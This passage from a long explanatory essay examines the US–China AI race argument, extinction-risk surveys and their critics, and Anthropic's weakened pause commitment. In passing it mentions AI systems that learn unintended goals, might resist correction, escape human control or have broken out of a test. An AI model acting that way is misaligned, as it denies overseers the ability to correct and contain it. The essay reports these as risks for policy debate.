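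These doubts about preventive war create a problem for people who want to warn Beijing about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that complacency about superintelligence may make war less likely, but it also leaves states careless about losing control of it. Anyone who convinces Chinese leaders that superintelligence could overpower humanity also shows them what the United States could do with one it controlled.

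*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. It proposed a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. That expectation should deter states from trying.

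For that to work, rivals have to notice the project in time, be able to damage it, and be willing to risk retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite disagreement over these conditions, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Rivals may therefore wait too long for certainty, or act on suspicion and start a war over a chatbot. The proposal also depends on states believing that superintelligence would bring decisive power, a belief that critics of the race mindset want to weaken.

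### Three contests with one name

People who talk about "the AI race" may mean a race for markets, for military use or for superintelligence, and coming second means losing something different in each.

In the race for markets, falling behind means losing sales. When he was the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this victory would last. Users can switch models easily, companies change places on the leaderboards every month, and AI products have few of the network effects that make a social network hard to leave.

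Coming second is far more serious in the race for military use, because a country could lose a battle or a war. But this race has no finish line, because weapons spread and each side keeps improving its own. Arbel and Tokson contrast it with the space race, which had an obvious end when someone planted a flag on the Moon. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A country that falls somewhat behind still has its nuclear deterrent.

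Only the race to superintelligence might leave the loser with nothing, and only if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage. Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology, says in a piece for the Lowy Institute that learning the term "decisive strategic advantage" helped him understand Silicon Valley, but that China's technological path makes him sceptical of the idea. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

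Advocates of racing often use evidence of commercial competition in AI to prove that there is a race to superintelligence. In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan is good evidence that China wants to sell AI and use it throughout its economy, but almost no evidence about whether it is pursuing superintelligence. The same caution applies to American policy. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This makes sense if the aim is to spread American technology, but very little sense if the two countries are racing to build something that would let one dominate the other. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

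Several American companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts their aims with Chinese plans for long-term development. If he is right, much of the race to superintelligence is among companies in California, which would still have reason to fear each other if China stopped.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

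The best evidence that the Chinese state is not racing is that it has not taken the steps one would expect in a race. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also tend to release their models quickly, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected whoever led in AI to dominate the world.

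Official documents are consistent with this view. The AI+ Initiative is meant to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and help China cope with an ageing population. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving control of it to whoever had them first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its goals five years from now. Published plans are weaker evidence than actions, though, because a government would not announce a secret project in them.

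Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence. So Americans are not the only ones who talk this way, and Alibaba is rich enough for its plans to matter. But a company's roadmap can be meant to impress investors and cloud customers, and it does not commit the government to anything. Prominent Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world, so building ever larger language models would not be enough.

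Spending would be a better test than speeches if the figures were easier to compare. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer gives a very different impression, reporting that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI and American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. These figures measure different things, and comparing Zhipu with OpenAI leaves out Alibaba's much larger resources. Total state spending would not settle the question either. Subsidies for chip factories and power stations help with all three contests, so a large sum could show great ambition without showing which contest it was meant for. Spending on a single giant training project under state control would be the most informative, and the critics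 are right that nobody has pointed to such a project.

Xi Jinping's remarks are harder to interpret. In June 2026 he warned of a loss of control, and a month later he said that countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control", CBS News reported. Such statements are easy to make and don't commit him to anything. They do suggest that he no longer regards powerful AI as science fiction, which might make him more careful but might also make him more interested in building it first.

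American politicians read too much into China's refusal to slow down. A country that wanted only better factories would also refuse to freeze a race while it was behind. In September, after Amodei called for democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, China's Foreign Ministry said that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese firms and officials, but that the United States and China could share cybersecurity practices and work together to stop terrorists from misusing AI.

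China is competing hard for markets, and some of its companies want superintelligence, but on balance the public evidence does not show the state racing to build it first. That evidence is much more likely to reveal a large national project than a small secret one or a private change of mind among a few leaders.

### How the story spread in Washington

If the evidence is this thin, why do so many Americans take the race for granted? Transformer's account draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others into how technology companies have used the idea of a race. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

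Defence companies made a similar case. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both companies won large contracts in this period. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In its 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. A political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has since raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.

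Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with special access to information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison is fair. Lobbying does not make the claim false, but many of the people in Washington who believe in the race may have heard about it from the same few companies, so it is unwise to treat the number of believers as evidence.

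Some of the people who feared extinction from superintelligence also helped to persuade Washington that whoever built it first would dominate the world. Transformer lists the RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy on AI and China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, funded both. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. The warning may have been right, but it gave officials a reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

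### If Beijing changes its mind

A defender of the race can accept all this evidence about China and still want to hurry. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates usually say China would race whatever the United States did. A more careful version of the argument is that China may not be racing now, but its leaders could decide to at a single meeting, and a country that had fallen behind would need years to build the chips, power stations and laboratories to catch up. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. Military planners often prepare for what a rival could do, because its intentions can change more easily than its industrial capacity.

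The reply is sound but limited, because the United States is ahead and China would have to catch up. Suppose the American lead is seven months and China suddenly begins to work a quarter faster. If American companies have kept their normal pace, China gains a quarter of a month each month, and after a year the United States still leads by four months. If they have stopped completely, China gains one and a quarter months each month and catches up in less than six months. The possibility of a change in Beijing is therefore a good argument against stopping for long without an agreement, but a much weaker argument for racing before the change has happened.

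The calculation would look worse if AI systems did most AI research. A Chinese project that gained three months on its American rivals every month would erase a seven-month lead in ten weeks, perhaps before American intelligence agencies understood what was happening. Anyone who expects such an intelligence explosion soon has more reason to worry both about Beijing's future intentions and about the United States rushing into an explosion of its own.

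The US government could prepare for a Chinese sprint without starting its own. It could keep spare computing power, protect its laboratories from theft and watch for new Chinese data centres. Beijing might still mistake these preparations for a race, especially if Washington kept describing its aim as global dominance.

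## How extinction probabilities are used and why some reject them

A government deciding whether to race needs some idea of how likely AI is to kill everyone, and of how much racing would change that chance. Nobody can measure either, so researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions. The published answers range from effectively zero to 99.99 per cent. That spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

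### What researchers asked, and whom

Katja Grace, who compared the race to a crowd on thin ice, also led the largest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version followed in 2025. In October 2023, her team wrote to researchers who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about risk would not be especially likely to respond. They received 2,778 replies, from 15 per cent of the working addresses.

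Most respondents then saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What probability do you put on... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same, within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

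The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

The last row should be lower than the first. AI could cause extinction through loss of control or in other ways, such as people using it to make weapons, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Each person saw only one question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but groups of this size would rarely differ so much by chance, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

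Grace and colleagues mention a much larger effect in another study, where college graduates who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates for AI nearly a million times lower than the others did. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' estimates would change that much, but they warn that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on questions such as geopolitical events, and 89 subject experts. The two groups went through four stages of forecasting and debate between June and October, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster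 put it at 0.38 per cent. These figures appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should ignore them.

To find out why, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned half, all subject experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical half, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement, so neither figure represents the views of experts or forecasters in general.

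In its newest round, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

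### Why the figures do not share a scale

Individuals' public estimates are less precise still. Evan Hubinger's post in support of Jacob Coxon, which Smith reproduces, does specify an event and a time frame. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, without a time frame, and reports that Dario Amodei spoke in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

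| Who | What the figure covers | By when | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Concerned experts in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
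| Sceptics in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
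| Amodei, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

These estimates can't be converted into a common unit without knowing things that the people who gave them haven't said. If the danger stayed the same every year, Hubinger's 10 per cent in ten years would add up to about 54 per cent by 2100. But if he thinks nearly all the danger comes when the first superintelligence appears, and expects that soon, his figure for 2100 might be barely higher than his figure for 2036.

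The events being forecast differ as much as the dates. A future in which everyone survives under machines that nobody can remove would count in the survey of AI researchers, but not in Hubinger's figure. A pandemic designed with AI that killed one person in eight would count for the 2026 panel, though the survivors could rebuild. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This forecast is conditional and does not include the probability that people will build superintelligence that way.

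Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still expect AI to do serious harm, so a low probability of extinction is not necessarily reassuring. The 2026 panel also forecast whether an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70 per cent likely, the median expert 62 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Four years earlier, superforecasters had given extinction a far lower probability than AI experts did. People also commonly make the opposite mistake, citing evidence that AI will cause a disaster as though it showed that the disaster would kill everyone.

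Estimates can depend on who is asked, even when the question is almost the same. Organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard put an adapted version of the survey's first question to their audience before the talks began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent and a median in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with the researchers' median of 5 per cent. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered bands instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so it was not a representative sample.

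The link between expertise and these estimates is harder to interpret. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Perhaps the arguments persuade those who study them, or perhaps people who are already frightened study them more. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

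Sources can differ even on one person's estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton at about 50 per cent, several times the lower end of the range that Axios reports. Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### What people do with the numbers

Most people find these numbers alarming. Axios compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody outside would accept that risk from an aircraft or a drug.

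An estimate of extinction risk can serve as a warning without being accurate. Passengers would want to get off a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and they would still want to if the true figure were 3 per cent. But comparing AI to such a plane leaves out rival countries. A passenger who gets off is safe from the crash, whereas a country that stops building AI is still exposed to an accident in someone else's laboratory. Defenders of the race can therefore agree that the danger deserves attention and still cite competition with China as a reason to continue.

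People who warn about extinction can also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Smith writes that more than half of the surveyed researchers thought superintelligence had a significant chance of making humanity extinct or causing something similarly bad. That is true if "significant" means 5 per cent, but at 10 per cent it is true for only one of the three wordings of the question. The typical respondent was unsure rather than convinced of doom. Smith leaves out that 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction.

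People can also use a probability to make a decision, which is a more demanding use. P(doom) is the wrong number for this because it combines futures in which countries race with futures in which they hold back. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid on course for the Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but people would still have to do the deflecting. An estimate can leave out human action for asteroids but not for AI, because the danger from AI exists only if people build the systems, and they work on making them controllable anyway in order to sell them.

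The 2026 panel's estimates come closest to the two numbers that matter, *r* for racing and *s* for holding back. Its median probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, with extinction as the worst case, is 10 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that speed adds danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. But the scenarios describe how fast AI advances everywhere, not what one country does. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the world might still be closer to the rapid scenario. The difference of 8 percentage points is therefore better evidence for a joint slowdown than for an American one.

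The people building AI show little sign of using their own estimates this way. *The Economics of p(doom)* observes that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 per cent and carried on developing AI at full speed. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he based it on recent events, not on a higher P(doom). His estimate was compatible with both full-speed development and a slowdown, so it did not determine which one he supported. He and the others may have relied on the futility reply, which applies however high the risk is.

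Some politicians treat a probability of extinction as enough reason for a moratorium. Common Dreams reported that Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent when he asked whether people shouldn't "do everything in our power" to prevent AI from escaping human control. His bill with Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

A probability of extinction does not by itself justify a moratorium. The moratorium would also have to lower the risk by enough to outweigh its disadvantages, which depends on whether other countries join and whether researchers can use the time. Supporters who base their case on a 10 or 20 per cent risk should also be able to say how low the figure would have to fall before they would lift the ban, and nobody could measure whether it had. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, the pause in the bill avoids this problem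 because it ends when Congress or an agency takes an action that everyone can see.

The survey most often cited in support of drastic action gives only limited support to a halt. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which global rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, assuming that all projects sped up or slowed down equally. About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress, while 70 per cent wanted safety research to have more priority. This suggests that AI researchers took the danger seriously but did not agree that slowing down was the remedy. They answered in 2023, before AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, and might answer differently now.

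### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may estimate extinction probabilities as an academic exercise or to guide a private company, but they object to governments relying on the estimates. They argue that when a liberal democracy restricts what people may do, it has to give reasons those people could accept, and that a probability alone is not such a reason. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think people should also ask for evidence from anyone who announces a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

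An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can accept. Political forecasters have a harder time. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still look at other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. We can't learn from any of these what we need to know, which is whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

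A well-tested theory can sometimes support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to larger asteroids and combine it with physical calculations of how much dust would ruin harvests around the world. There is no comparable theory for AI, because its future depends on research, companies and governments, and no equation connects these to the chance of losing control.

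That leaves judgement as the basis for the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. The forecasts varied widely, even though the participants were well informed and had spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it was indistinguishable from zero on the organisers' chart.

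Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions, such as elections, is little evidence that a forecaster can predict extinction, and that an ordinary record would not even show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G never reports a probability below 1 per cent. This affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it barely worsens G's score, so luck hides the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of beating G under the logarithmic score, a common measure based on the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which squares the error,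 F would need about a trillion.

This goes too far, because F and G forecast different events in their example, so much of the luck comes from which events each one gets. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. A tournament could therefore expose someone who exaggerates rare risks, though it would take a long time and a great many questions. The first part of their reply still holds, since someone excellent at forecasting dam failures may have no idea about superintelligence.

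An AI company's share price also reveals almost nothing about how likely investors think human extinction is, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent above their offer price on the first day of trading. The Business Times found this both perverse and sensible, because nothing will matter if the warnings are right and investors will profit if they are wrong.

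Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and in parts of the safety community a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to lean towards the higher end of the range, because the penalty is infinite if they give zero probability to something that then happens. Experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, but policymakers do not know how to read them and end up with vague fears again. Lina Khan, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent.

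The harm comes when someone multiplies an extinction probability by the value of everyone alive, or of everyone who might ever live. Even a 1 per cent risk then seems to justify stopping AI development, and if the loss is counted as infinite, any probability above zero would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help at every estimate of the risk, including a negligible one.

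### Ignorance can also raise the number

Uncertainty does not always justify a lower estimate of extinction risk. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four protections holds. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might ban it in time, a powerful AI might have goals that leave humans alone, or people might detect and switch off the dangerous systems.

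Someone with no idea whether the four protections would hold might give each an even chance of failing. Multiplying those chances gives a probability of doom of one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. Grossi argues that such indifference should lead to a higher figure than one might first suggest, because of how the protections relate to one another.

The estimate can change greatly if the protections depend on one another. Suppose that a ban and the detection of dangerous systems both depend on whether governments take the danger seriously, so that the two hold or fail together. There are then only three coin tosses, and the figure doubles to 12.5 per cent. If one common cause determined whether all four protections held, it would be 50 per cent. The estimate changes even though the person making it knows no more or less about each protection. Race dynamics are an obvious candidate for such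 a common cause, since the pressure that makes a ban hard to agree on also shortens the time for alignment research and testing.

Grossi adds that two deeper kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate. Decision theorists call them option uncertainty, which is not knowing what would follow from each available choice, and state-space uncertainty, which is not knowing whether the list of possible situations is complete. There might be a fifth protection that nobody has thought of, or a way for AI to kill everyone that gets around all four, so it is unclear whether the estimate should be raised or lowered. Grossi's point counts against confident optimists as much as confident pessimists, and he does not offer a more accurate figure.

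### Acting without a reliable number

Governments often have to act on the judgement of experts who disagree. Yoshua Bengio told Canadian members of parliament that nobody can know the future, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said that AI researchers foresee outcomes ranging from wonderful to human extinction, and that computer science can explain how the terrible ones might come about. He concluded that governments should fund research to better predict what will happen, and guard against the catastrophic cases in the meantime.

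This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons. A minister could defend a safety rule by explaining how systems learn unintended goals and why they might resist correction, and by pointing to agents that have already broken out of a test. Citizens can examine and dispute these reasons, none of which includes a percentage. The same reasons are a weaker defence of a complete ban, because the more people must give up for a policy, the more they will want to know how likely the danger is as well as how it would arise.

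A range of estimates can also be enough to settle a choice. Suppose that a safety measure would halve the risk of extinction, and that people would judge its drawbacks to be as bad as a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2 per cent. If the figures are taken at face value, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38 per cent) and the median AI expert (3 per cent) should both support it despite their disagreement. The sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, would not. Now suppose that a long halt to AI development would also halve the risk, but with drawbacks twenty times as bad. The risk would have to be above 4 per cent to justify the halt, and both medians are below that.

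Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same approach when they call for policies that are compatible with many estimates. But they add that such policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and one of their readers asked why the policies should not also have to be adequate if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because a rule that would be worth having in any case, such as better protection of computer networks, may do far too little if the chance of extinction really is 10 per cent. Choosing only policies that suit optimists means acting as though the risk were low.

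Their standard also creates a problem for the race argument. There is no reference class for a superintelligence that defeats nuclear deterrence, no tested theory of how long a dictatorship backed by one would last, and no forecaster with a record of predicting such things. If extinction probabilities are too speculative to justify slowing down, the probability of permanent Chinese rule is also too speculative to justify hurrying. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Advocates of racing may bear that burden too. A race mostly leaves companies alone, but it imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and the export controls that usually accompany it restrict what companies may sell.

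### An unreliable estimate is not a low one

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that nobody knows whether the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or 20, but it does not follow that the chance is small. Similarly, if an engineer's instruments fail and she cannot tell how much weight a bridge will bear, drivers should not conclude that the bridge is safe.

The step from saying that P(doom) can only be guessed at to saying that it is low is easy to miss, because it often happens within a sentence. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says that any guess at P(doom) is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is itself a guess at P(doom). He may have good grounds for it, such as his view that today's methods will not lead to human-level intelligence, but the wildness of other people's guesses does not support it. Hinton is more consistent when he calls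 his own figure a gut feeling and remains worried.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same unsupported inference at the end of their essay. After arguing that nobody can estimate the risk, they write that restrictions on AI development are not only unnecessary but likely to increase it. The reader who pressed them on high risks saw that if the risk is uncertain, it could be high as well as low. To know that restrictions are unnecessary, one has to know that the danger is fairly low or that the restrictions would not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for their claim in a later essay, so it may have other support, but the unreliability of forecasts does not support it.

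Rendall and colleagues find a related argument in the work of the political scientist James Fearon. He asked how anyone can define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of, and he seems to treat this as a reason to discount the threat. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Marc Andreessen's complaint that the extinction warning makes no testable prediction has the same limitation. Even if he is right and the warning is not yet science, the danger could still be real.

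A more careful way to dismiss the risk is to admit that it may be real and ignore it anyway. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks philosophers who dismiss the danger to say whether they think the chance is negligible or would ignore even a considerable chance. The first is a factual claim that needs evidence, while the second is a view about how to make decisions, and anyone who holds it should explain which other speculative dangers they would also ignore. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly objects to the idea, in Narayanan and Kapoor's later work, that one can put some dangers into a category of "speculative risk" and then give the whole category a low priority.

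People who fear extinction err in the opposite direction. They start from the fact that experts cannot rule it out, cite a median of 5 per cent, and soon treat that figure as something researchers discovered about AI. The figure is the median opinion of people who answered a questionnaire in October 2023, and a differently worded question produced a median of 10 per cent. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience that for most of them the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Because people can die of many things, the most likely single cause may still have a chance well below one half, though a listener might take the claim to mean that they would probably die that way.

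Criticism of surveys can show that estimates of extinction risk are unreliable, but it cannot show that the risk is close to zero. This matters for the race argument because denying the danger works as a reply only if the risk is close to zero. Anyone who accepts only that the estimates are unreliable still has to decide whether to race without knowing how large the danger is.

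## Whether competition weakens safety in practice

The behaviour of companies with close rivals is better evidence of how much danger comes from racing than estimates of extinction risk, which do not measure this. The formal models predict that a company will take fewer precautions than it would without rivals, and that the shortfall will grow as those rivals catch up, but not that it will take none. A weakened safety promise is therefore only partial support for the models, and a two-week pause in work does not refute them.

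In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, citing other developers' behaviour as a reason. But between August and November that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work to make it safer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that specify the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

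By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the promise depended on ASL-3, a security standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, made the promise depend on competitors instead. Version 3.4, from July 2026, kept that condition and added a looser assurance.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | Wording |
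| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
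| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same case, and others at the company's discretion | "would strongly consider pausing" |

The new condition is met only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic will also match its competitors' level of safety, and delay its own work if necessary, if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay its work.

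None of this covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In the models, pressure is greatest in that case, which is also where Anthropic promises least. A longer lead allows more caution, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This adds to the futility reply the claim that restraint could make things worse. Anthropic also wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to what it expected its rivals to do. The race models suggest that such expectations alone can make a company less careful.

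People disagreed about how much the new version of Anthropic's policy had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the new version, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. In the discussion on the LessWrong forum, a critic answered that the old text read as unconditional, and that the move to a conditional policy was "massive".

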